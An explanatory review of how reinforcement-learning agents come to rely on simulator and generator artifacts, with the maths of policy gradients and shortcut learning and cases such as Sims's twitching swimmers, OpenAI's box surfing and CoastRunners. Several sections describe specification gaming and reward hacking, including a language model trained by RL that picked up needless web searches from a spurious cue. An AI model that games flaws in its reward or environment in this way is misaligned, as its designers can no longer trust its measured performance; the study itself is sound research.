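# Simulator and Generator Artifacts as Reward Cues for Reinforcement Learning Agents

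## What is a simulator artifact, and when does it predict reward?

A simulator artifact is a feature of a training environment that results from how the environment was built or generated and does not exist where the trained system has to work. Artifacts cause particular trouble in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more of it. Engineers train many robots this way in simulation because real robots are slow, break, and can hurt people. If a fault in the simulator helps the agent earn reward, training strengthens behaviour that depends on the fault, and that behaviour may fail on the real robot.

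### One simulated robot

A soft robotic fish from ETH Zurich can carry the basic terms. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller to make the fish swim to a target. The fish has a single motor, which pulls on two tendons and so bends a flexible tail. All the training took place in MuJoCo, a physics engine, meaning a program that computes how bodies move and collide. At each control step the agent receives 24 numbers, its observation: the motor's angle and speed, how fast the body is turning, where the target was in the last three camera frames, and a few others. It responds with six numbers, its action, which set the frequency and shape of the tail beat. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, in this case a neural network with about 175,000 parameters. The reward at each step is

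$$r = -d - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert + 1000\cdot\mathbf{1}[d < 0.05\ \text{m}]$$

where *d* is the distance to the target and *a* is the action. The fish loses a little for being far away, loses a little more for large actions, and gains 1,000 on coming within five centimetres.

The rewards from one attempt at the task (an episode) add up to the return. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the expected return of a policy π in an environment *M* as

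$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

with a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with a high return in the simulator. The robot's owner wants a high return in the pool. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute difference between those two returns the performance gap, and they keep it apart from the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments themselves. The distinction is worth keeping, because a simulator can be wrong in a great many ways and still produce a policy that works. The errors can sit in any part of the loop: Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, sort them by whether they affect what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the world moves to its next state, or how much reward follows.

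### Where training environments come from

The oldest source of artifacts is a physics engine joined to a renderer, which draws what a camera would see. The engine advances the world in steps of a few milliseconds and simplifies the physics to run quickly. Aljalbout and colleagues list some common shortcuts: perfectly rigid bodies, contact at single points, crude friction, and numerical methods whose small errors accumulate over time. Two engines can also simplify the same event differently. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap between two bodies over several steps. PhysX, which many other robot simulators use, treats contact as hard and pushes the bodies apart within one step.

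A learned world model replaces hand-written physics with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows each action. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt one such system for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and motor commands. For each policy update, it feeds its predictions back in as input for 100 steps, or two seconds of imagined walking, so a small error can grow. Events occur in this world only if the model predicts them. A second network predicts whether the imagined robot has fallen, but the recording available to Singh contains no falls.

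The same loop can run inside a video model. Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, trained inside a video model that learned largely from existing recordings, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). *WoVR+* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, uses a video model as the environment and a separate reward model to score the imagined attempts, so errors can come from either model.

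A third source combines the other two. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates furnished rooms from a written description, with estimated physical properties for each object, and loads them into an ordinary physics simulator. *SimFoundry* (2026) does something similar from a single video. The generator supplies the layout, shapes and weights, and human-written code supplies the motion. Either half can introduce an artifact, such as a wrongly guessed mass or a chair that starts partly inside a table. Pfaff and colleagues report collisions for fewer than 2 percent of objects and find that 96 percent stay stable once the physics runs, which is good but still leaves a few artifacts in any large building.

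### What the builder models, and what fills the gaps

The most useful definition of an artifact comes from *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997). Jakobi produced robot controllers by artificial evolution, which keeps and mutates the best-scoring candidates, rather than by reinforcement learning. The difference hardly matters here, since both methods search for whatever scores well.

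Jakobi observes that no simulation models everything. The builder selects some real interactions between robot and world that the desired behaviour can depend on, such as how the wheels respond to the motors or how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. Jakobi calls these the base set. But the simulation has to be a complete world to the robot, so arbitrary features must fill the gaps that the base set leaves. Jakobi calls these features the implementation aspects of the simulation.

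Suppose the builder of a simulator knows only that a certain sensor, pointed in a certain direction, returns a value between 0 and 13. The simulator still has to return a specific number, so it might return 7 every time or spread the values evenly over the range. The range is part of the base set, but the constant 7 is an implementation aspect. A controller that comes to depend on the 7 is relying on the builder's choice, not on a known property of the real sensor.

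Jakobi's own maze simulation has a more physical example. A small wheeled robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on one side, and must turn toward that side at a T-junction. The program contains no junction. It runs the robot along one corridor, lifts it out, rotates it by 90 degrees and drops it into the middle of a second corridor. Ahead and to the sides, everything matches the real maze. Behind the robot stands a continuous wall, where the real maze has the opening the robot has just come through. The robot's infrared sensors can detect that wall, so a controller could in principle learn to use it. (Jakobi varied those readings at random between trials to prevent exactly this.)

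A controller is "base set exclusive" if its behaviour depends only on the base set. If the base set is also accurate, the controller behaves the same in simulation and reality, however strange the rest of the simulation is. Because this is a property of the controller, the same simulator can produce one controller that ignores the false wall and another that steers by it. Counting a simulator's faults is therefore not enough to determine whether a policy trained in it will transfer.

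The scheme also applies to learned world models, although implementation aspects are harder to identify there. Jakobi warned that these aspects are often accidental and hard to spot, but a person writing a simulator by hand at least decides what to model. When a network is trained on recordings, nobody specifies a base set, and nobody can find the implementation aspects by reading the code.

### Exploits and cues

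An artifact can mislead training through what the agent does or through what it observes.

An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward by making the artifact happen. The fish has a likely one. MuJoCo's fluid model keeps no memory of the water's earlier motion, so there is no wake, and thrust depends only on how fast the tail is moving at that instant. For a tail beat of amplitude *A* and frequency *f*,

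$$v = A\cdot 2\pi f, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2$$

In the fluid model used by Maloney and colleagues, halving the amplitude of the tail beat and doubling its frequency leaves the thrust unchanged. When they let a policy command the motor angle directly, it settled on a small, fast flutter that barely moves the tail. The model had been fitted to real swimming between 1 and 4 beats per second, but the fluttering policy put only 44 percent of its tail-velocity power below 4 hertz, compared with 97 percent for a policy with a capped beat frequency. In Jakobi's terms, the thrust formula belongs to the base set inside the fitted range and is gap-filling above it. Maloney and colleagues expected the flutter to fail in real water but never tested it on the fish, so it is only a probable exploit.

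A cue is an observed feature that the policy uses to predict where reward is or which action earns it, and the agent need not act on the feature itself. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent trained on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied heavily on the score and timer in the corner of the screen. The training levels unfold the same way each time, so the timer indicates how far along the level the character is. Agents shown only the scoreboard still reached the target reward in training. The artifact is the match between the timer's reading and the right button to press, which is missing in new levels even though they also have a timer.

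An artifact that an agent exploits needs a different repair (correcting the fluid model) from one that it uses as a cue (hiding the timer). Removing the artifact stops an exploit from earning reward, but an agent that relied on it as a cue may keep all its skill and use that skill to pursue the wrong goal, which is one form of goal misgeneralization.

Many artifacts do not help the agent. Zhou and colleagues traced one in a robot benchmark that runs on PhysX. After a robot arm correctly places a can in a basket, the engine calculates an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the thin basket wall, although the two do not touch, and removes the overlap in a single step. In one episode, this raised the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out. On five tasks that involve placing things in containers, such ejections occurred in 40 of one model's 44 failures. They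 also occurred in 19 of its successes, because the ejected can sometimes lands back in the basket.

Zhou and colleagues tested policies that had already been trained. An agent trained under such physics would presumably learn to avoid the ejections, perhaps by setting cans down in some odd way that no real basket requires. That behavior would also depend on an artifact. An artifact matters for training if it, or the action that triggers it, correlates with either higher or lower return reliably enough for the policy to use the correlation.

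### Bad rewards and plain errors

Some surprising successes in simulators don't involve an artifact. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was rewarded for its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing, and scored 20 percent higher on average than human players without finishing the race. The game worked as its makers built it, and the fault was in rewarding the agent for score when its designers wanted it to finish the race.

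A rough way to tell a simulator artifact from a flawed reward is to keep the reward unchanged, move the agent to the target setting, and see whether the behaviour still earns reward. If it does, the reward is at fault. Circling the lagoon earns reward in every copy of CoastRunners. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a success check credits a robot for pushing a part to the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. The check would still credit the loose part in a real workshop, so the fault is in the check rather than the simulator's physics.

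Researchers disagree about whether to separate simulator bugs from flawed rewards. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count exploiting a simulator bug as one more way of satisfying a badly specified task, because they include the choice of training environment in the specification. In one of their examples, a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and they see no deep difference between that and a false assumption about the reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, do separate flawed rewards from weaknesses in the environment, but their classification depends on how the designers fixed the problem. They describe StarCraft II agents that ran out of the zone in which they had control. The game's competent built-in program then took over and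 fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a weakness in the environment because the designers changed the zone's boundary. They say it would have counted as a flawed reward if the designers had added a penalty instead.

Krakovna and colleagues are right that both are designers' mistakes. The distinction still matters for transfer, because a perfect simulator would stop the walker from sliding but would not change the boat's behavior.

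A simulator artifact also differs from a plain inaccuracy, such as the wrong friction or the wrong motor, that the policy never exploits. For example, Maloney and colleagues trained the policy that they eventually used on the fish in the pool with a simulated motor that followed commands almost perfectly and without delay. They later measured the real motor and found that it was weak, heavy and about 14 milliseconds late. The policy still brought the fish within five centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials and 5 of 8 disturbed ones. The motor error may have hurt performance, but the policy's success plainly did not depend on having an ideal motor. Jakobi classes such errors as inaccuracies in the base set, which a controller has to tolerate, and distinguishes them from implementation aspects, which it has to ignore.

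The boundary can shift. The fish's fluid model is a simplification at every frequency, but it became exploitable only once a policy was free to flutter.

### The radio on the laboratory bench

The definition so far covers physical experiments as well as computer simulations, and an experiment with real electronics shows that it should. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer wired each candidate circuit through a board of programmable switches, measured its output, and bred new ones from the best. The score rewarded a strong output, a frequency near 25 kilohertz, and steadiness.

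Some circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when the researchers checked them with an oscilloscope. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond measuring period for the circuits to score well. Although the signals were real, they were an artifact of the training site, because a circuit that needs them would stop working in a room without them.

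The radio is a mixed case because it resulted partly from Layzell's choice of reward. Oscillation almost never arises by chance among bare transistors, so he rewarded output strength, even when the output was noise, to give evolution a starting point.

An earlier experiment of Layzell's is easier to interpret. Some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope stayed plugged in, because they were using it as an electrical path to ground. In a software model, replacing the oscilloscope with a resistor was enough to make the circuit work. Another finding is harder to interpret. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. But when the researchers loaded the circuit again, it ran whether the iron was on or off, provided they set the switches in the original order. They suspected that a leftover electrical charge was the cause.

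Whether the oscilloscope counts as an artifact depends on where the circuit has to work. If the circuit would always stay on that bench with the instrument attached, the oscilloscope would be an ordinary component. Training on real hardware does not remove the problem. According to Bird and Layzell, it can widen the problem because nobody decides in advance which influences can reach a real sensor, as a programmer does for a simulated one.

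## Why does training favour an artifact over the task?

Reinforcement learning has no separate step in which the agent works out why it was rewarded. An artifact that helps earn or predict reward therefore gains influence over the policy in the same way as a real feature of the task, sometimes faster.

### What one update does

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. The family includes PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the most common training algorithms. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives the direction of the adjustment as

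$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, *s* for the state the agent observes, *a* for the action it takes, and *Q* for the return it can expect afterwards. The algorithm estimates the average in the formula from a batch of episodes played with the current policy. For every action in the batch, it finds the small change in parameters that would have made that action more likely in that state, which is the fraction in the formula. It multiplies each change by the return that followed, adds up the results, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with a new batch.

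The formula has no term for whether the action caused the reward. Repetition partly makes up for this. The agent chooses actions with some randomness, so over many episodes it tries different ones in the same state, and an action that makes no difference earns no more reward than its alternatives. But the agent does not randomize its observations. If a glint on the screen always accompanies the right choice, the agent never sees one without the other, and the parameters that respond to the glint get credit whenever that choice is rewarded.

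Even a perfect test of cause and effect would not reveal a simulator exploit. The robotic fish's fast flutter does cause thrust in MuJoCo, and nothing in the simulator shows whether it would also do so in water.

### Two doors

Suppose reward lies behind one of two doors. A sign points to the correct door 90 percent of the time. In the simulator, a rendering fault produces a faint shimmer at the correct door 98 percent of the time. The two cues err independently, so episodes divide as follows.

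| Sign | Shimmer | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 88.2% |
| wrong | right | 9.8% |
| right | wrong | 1.8% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.2% |

The shimmer and the sign disagree in 11.6 percent of episodes, and the shimmer is right in about 84 percent of those. The best simulated policy therefore always follows the shimmer and scores 98 percent, while following the sign would score 90 percent.

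A very small policy shows how the updates get there. Give it one weight for the sign, *u*, and one for the shimmer, *v*. Code each cue as +1 or −1 according to the door it indicates, and let a logistic function σ turn the weighted sum into a probability of choosing each door. With a reward of 1 for the right door, the average update is proportional to

$$\Delta u \propto 0.88\,\sigma'(u+v) - 0.08\,\sigma'(v-u)$$
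$$\Delta v \propto 0.88\,\sigma'(u+v) + 0.08\,\sigma'(v-u)$$

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, which shrinks toward zero as the policy becomes sure of its choice. The 0.88 comes from the episodes in which the cues agree (88.2 minus 0.2 percent) and the 0.08 from those in which they disagree (9.8 minus 1.8). At the start both weights are zero, and they rise almost together, in a ratio of five to six. Before long the policy is nearly certain whenever the cues agree, and those episodes stop changing it much. The disagreements then matter more, and they raise the shimmer's weight at the sign's expense. If training continues, *v* keeps growing, while *u* peaks at about 1.4 and slips back toward 1.2.

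In the target setting, if the shimmer still appears but at a random door, the agent follows it and scores 50 percent.

Without the shimmer, the score depends on what else the agent learned. A policy that always falls back on the sign scores 90 percent, and one that never learned the sign scores 50. The small policy above has a leftover weight of 1.2, which makes it follow the sign 77 percent of the time and score about 72 percent. If it always takes the door it rates more likely, it scores 90. Simulated return does not distinguish these policies, because the shimmer was always present in training and they all approach 98 percent.

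The shimmer loses its advantage when it is less reliable in training than the sign. If the shimmer is 85 percent reliable, the sign is right in 61 percent of the cases where the two disagree, and the best policy ignores the shimmer. So an ideal learner favours an artifact over the real cue only when the artifact predicts reward better.

### When the agent's own habits strengthen a cue

The two-door example fixes each cue's reliability. In most tasks, reliability also depends on where the agent goes, which changes as it learns. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the resulting problem policy confounding. In its maze experiment, an agent sees a green or purple signal at one end and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other. Once the agent has settled on one route for each colour, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose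 correctly. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed them from one route to the other. The agents could no longer choose the right goal, even though both routes had been in the maze during training.

Suau analyses an even simpler task, a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent always starts near the key. Even if it moves at random, it already has the key on 83 percent of its visits to the door, and if it picks the best action 90 percent of the time, this rises to more than 99 percent. The agent can therefore learn to walk through the door without checking whether it has the key.

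A robot in a real corridor could form the same habit, so neither of these correlations is a simulator artifact. But the same process can make an artifact a more reliable cue. A rendering flaw that occurs only along the agent's preferred route would become a nearly perfect sign of being on course, even if it was a poor sign when the agent still wandered. The timer in *Sonic* tracks progress for much the same reason.

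Many algorithms weaken this effect by multiplying by the advantage, which is the return minus the average return for that state, instead of by the raw return. At the door, stepping forward has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so with raw returns the failures add nothing to the update. If the agent attends only to its location and still moves at random, the advantages are 0.305 and −0.695, so a rare failure counts for more than a common success. In three small grid worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages coped when Suau forced them off their usual paths, but agents trained on raw returns did not. However, most PPO implementations also rescale the advantages within each batch, and this made agents fail again in the key-and-door task. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

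### Picking the luckiest policy

Training can favour a policy that benefits from simulator errors even when no single error is large or systematic. It searches a great many policies for one with a high simulated return. Some score well because they are good at the task and others because the simulator happens to err in their favour, and simulated return does not distinguish between them.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, name the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Let ξ stand for the simulator's physical settings, such as masses and friction, which the builder knows only roughly. Let *J*(θ) be a policy's return averaged over all plausible settings, and let

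$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

be its average return in *n* simulators drawn at random. The best score in those simulators is at least as high as the score of any particular policy θ:

$$\max_{\theta'} \hat J_n(\theta') \ge \hat J_n(\theta)$$

Average both sides over all possible draws of simulators. The right side becomes *J*(θ), because a sample average is correct on average. The inequality holds for every policy, including the truly best one, so

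$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \ge 0$$

A simulator can estimate every policy's performance correctly on average and still overestimate the policy that scores highest. This follows from Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, since the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages.

Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 0, and a simulator's score for each is off by +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The best score is +1 unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The best score therefore averages 1 − 2/1,024, or about 0.998, although the top-scoring policy that the engineer deploys has a true value of 0.

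Averaging over more simulators reduces the error. With 100 independent simulators, each policy's average error is typically around 0.1, and the best of the ten policies averages about 0.15. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected best score never rises as the number of simulators *n* grows. This is one argument for domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings during training.

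Adding simulators does not help with errors that all of them share. Suppose every simulator runs on the same engine, and one of the ten policies triggers a contact bug worth +1. That policy's average advantage stays at 1 however many simulators are used, so it will keep winning. Similarly, randomizing the fish's mass and motor would not add the missing wake to the simulated water. The bias *b* does not include such an error, because *J* is itself an average over simulators that contain it.

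### A rule for when to stop

Nobody can compute *b* directly, because that would require an infinite set of simulators. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is the difference in return between the best available policy and a given policy. Their algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), uses the estimate to determine when training can stop.

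SPOTA trains a candidate policy on a random set of simulators. It then draws several fresh sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. Next it runs the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and records how much more reward the reference earns. A large difference suggests that the candidate is overfitted to its own training set. SPOTA resamples these differences to compute an upper confidence bound on their average. If the bound is at or below a threshold β chosen by the engineer, training ends. Otherwise SPOTA enlarges the sets of simulators and starts another round with a new candidate. The method takes a lot of computation, most of which goes into reference policies that are used only for comparison.

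Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two real machines without further training on the hardware. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They ran each policy 40 times on the first and 10 times on the second. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's settings had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with randomization, using SPOTA or the older method EPOpt, succeeded in most cases.

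EPOpt also transferred, so randomization explains the transfer more than the stopping rule does. The trials do not establish that the failed policies were exploiting anything. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the friction value was wrong for the ball task, and a policy can be fragile to wrong friction without exploiting it. The guarantee applies to new simulators from the same random distribution, and it extends to a real robot only if that distribution covers the robot.

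### Networks prefer what is easy to extract

Unlike the ideal learner in the two-door example, real networks don't always favour the more reliable cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated classification problems with two hidden features. The core feature was right 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut feature was less reliable but had a larger amplitude in the input.

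Networks preferred the less reliable shortcut when the difference in amplitude was large enough. In one setting the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time and had 64 times the amplitude, and deeper networks over-relied on it more than shallow ones did. A standard image network also relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a small square, even though the square's colour was the more reliable cue. Using several approximations, Hermann and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network has no such bias if it is purely linear, but does if it has ReLU units, the usual nonlinear building block.

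Keeping the shimmer's reliability below 90 percent is therefore not enough to make it safe. An agent could learn to follow a large, bright shimmer that is right 85 percent of the time instead of a small sign that is right 90 percent of the time, even though following the sign would earn more reward in the simulator itself. Greater reliability may also make a cue more available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available to the network as its correlation with the true label increased.

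*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how an easy feature can keep a network from learning a harder one. In classification, examples the network already gets right contribute little to further learning. If the network can use an easy feature to classify most examples correctly early in training, little signal is left for learning other features. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to common features that slow the learning of rare ones.

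The later paper demonstrates the effect with coloured digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and a digit's colour agrees with its label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1 percent in training and 23.7 percent in the test, while one that saw only grey digits scored about 73 percent in both. In a similar thought experiment, a network that studies a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves can learn to read the arrows without learning chess.

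The theory covers classifiers trained with a cross-entropy objective, not reinforcement learning, but learning stalls in a similar way in the small two-door policy. Its weight for the sign stops rising once the two cues together determine the policy's choice in most episodes.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

An agent can rely on an indirect cue even when the direct one is visible. According to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), agents that reach the maximum score in the Atari game Pong use the vertical position of the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. The computer-controlled paddle follows the ball closely and is much larger than it.

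Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, ran a more controlled test on a seven-billion-parameter language model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. Every factual question carried an irrelevant cue, such as a label that looks like a web-index entry. When they then added the same cue to mathematics problems, the share of answers that involved a web search rose from 0.9 to 40.1 percent on one set of school problems.

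The question shows whether it is about facts or arithmetic, so the model did not need the cue. But a needless search did not lower the reward as long as the final answer was right, so training put little pressure on the model to stop searching needlessly.

Yang and colleagues also varied how often a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, accompanied factual questions in training. The increase in needless searches on harder problems was 21.7 percentage points when the cue always accompanied factual questions, 11.7 points when it did so 80 percent of the time, and zero at 70 percent. This looks like a threshold, but they trained each version only once, so its exact position is uncertain.

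The habit also seems to need a skill that the agent has learned and a cue that already suggests the action. Programming cues attached to the mathematics problems produced almost no needless use of code. The model had barely improved at those problems during training, whereas its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45 to 75 percent. When the researchers attached the programming cues to the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. If this pattern holds more widely, agents will become more prone to such habits as they become more capable, but one small model is weak evidence for that.

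An agent may also keep a useless cue because training doesn't remove it. Song and colleagues studied a linear control problem in which the agent observes the state in two forms, one that is the same on every level and one that changes between levels. On a single training level, a policy does equally well using either copy or any mixture of the two. In a one-step version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent cannot eliminate the part of the policy that uses the changing copy. The policy therefore does worse on new levels.

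Song and colleagues found that adding layers and widening them reduced the loss on new levels in the full problem. This appears to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that depth makes shortcuts worse, but Song and colleagues added purely linear layers, and their two copies were equally informative. Network size alone does not predict how much an agent will rely on an artifact.

### How general is the preference?

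Researchers disagree about how far the preference for easy features extends. In an influential 2020 demonstration, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, so that either half was enough to classify the pair. Their networks relied on the digit alone, and changing the photograph made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task with a spectral analysis that picks out each network's leading components, and reports that networks generally do attend to the photograph. The two results may be compatible if a network can learn a feature without using it for its decisions. In that case, the agent at the doors might have learned more about the sign than its behaviour shows.

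Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace the preference for simple solutions largely to ReLU units. Replacing ReLUs with units whose shape they optimized for each dataset let them steer networks toward different features of the same images. ReLUs were already close to the best units they could find for ordinary image classification, but not for tabular data and several other tasks. The preference therefore depends partly on which units a designer chooses.

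Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preference depends on the amount of data. In their account, a network behaves as if it were minimizing

$$L(p) + N\cdot D(p)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe a solution *p*, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of bits per example lost to imperfect prediction. With few examples the first term dominates and the simplest usable feature prevails, even if it is unreliable. With more examples the network can move to a better and more complex feature, which may be the real one. With more still, it can move on to a complicated feature that predicts even better but holds only in the training environments.

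This last stage matters for simulators because they can produce almost unlimited training data. Suppose the shimmer is so subtle that a rule for detecting it takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a rule for reading the sign. Predicting the right door from the shimmer takes about 0.33 fewer bits per episode than predicting it from the sign, so the total saving exceeds the extra 1,000 bits after roughly 3,000 episodes. Marty and colleagues developed the theory for supervised learning, where the data do not depend on the learner's actions, and its extension to reinforcement learning is untested. If it does extend, an artifact's subtlety will keep an agent from relying on it only in short training runs.

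## Which physics quirks have agents exploited, and what happened on real robots?

Agents have exploited hand-built simulators mainly through numerical errors that create energy, contact rules that push bodies apart too hard, forces with nothing to push against, and gaps at the edges of the program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of the early cases, all from artificial evolution, as reported by the researchers who saw them. Few of these agents controlled a physical machine. The best evidence about real robots comes from indoor navigation, where researchers ran the same policies in a simulator and in the room it copied.

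### Errors that create energy

The simplest way for a physics engine to compute each step, Euler's method, treats every speed and force as constant until the next one. A weight on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong. If *x* is its position, *v* its velocity, ω its natural frequency in radians per second and *h* the length of a step, Euler's method computes

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

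The weight's energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$. Putting the new values into that expression gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

The simulated spring gains a little energy at every step, whereas a real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant. The gain per step grows with the square of the frequency. With one-millisecond steps, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 percent more energy in one second of simulated time. One that swings ten times a second ends that second with about 50 times its starting energy.

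Karl Sims encountered this problem in the early 1990s while evolving the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures. The first version of his simulator used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures selected for swimming learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the method's accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims fixed this fault and others, and the creatures then evolved physically possible ways of moving. The web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still offers a reel of outtakes with the "unexpected methods of cheating."

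Nick Cheney and colleagues later found a related fault while evolving soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, and the long steps let the lowest cells sink into the ground before the program detected a collision and forced them back out. This added energy, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The artifact shaped the robots' bodies as well as their behaviour. To stop it, the team had to increase damping on contact with the ground, raise the minimum body size, and change the rule for the step length.

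### Contact rules that push too hard

The soft robots got their energy from the same kind of correction that threw the can out of the basket in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. An agent that can create an overlap gets a push from the simulator without having to supply the energy. Some of Sims's creatures, selected for jumping, knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air.

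In the video game NERO, players train simulated robots and place walls for them to steer around. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial game engine.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game in MuJoCo where two teams of reinforcement learning agents found several physics faults. Hiders earn +1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earn the opposite. Agents can move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. Seekers cannot move for the first 40 percent of each episode, which gives hiders time to prepare. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders learned to deprive seekers of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the play area at an angle that sent it through the wall.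 According to the technology site Packt Hub, seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upward.

A simulator fault can also change behaviour by making the task harder. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that took five times as long as usual to evolve a way of reaching targets, because a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled its main motor. The evolved controllers turned the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and repeated this until the arm arrived. The bug gave the controllers no advantage, but it led them to evolve a movement that an arm with a working motor does not need. Bad contact physics could provoke the same kind of workaround.

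### A push with nothing to push against

The best-known exploit from hide-and-seek is box surfing. The hiders began building shelters from boxes after about 25 million episodes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and by about 110 million the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at that point, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, admitted in its announcement that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

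A person standing on a crate cannot move it across a room by pulling on it, because the crate pulls back equally and the two forces cancel out. An outside force, usually from the floor, has to push them both. In the simulator, the movement action applies a force directly to the agent whether or not it touches the ground, and no other object receives the opposite force. If the agent is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves with it.

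Whether box surfing relies on an artifact depends on the target setting, as with Layzell's oscilloscope. Surfing would not work on a physical robot. Baker and colleagues were not training agents for a robot, but they list surfing among the small inaccuracies that their agents were very skilled at exploiting.

The hiders' policy also came to depend on this artifact, although they never used it themselves. They responded to the exploit by locking every box before they built a shelter. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do this, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. If no agent could surf, locking every box would waste much of the preparation time.

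Random variation did not prevent these exploits. Baker and colleagues varied the rooms, the boxes and the number of players between episodes, but the movement rule stayed the same. When they reduced the variation, fewer of the six stages of strategy appeared.

### Gaps at the edges of the program

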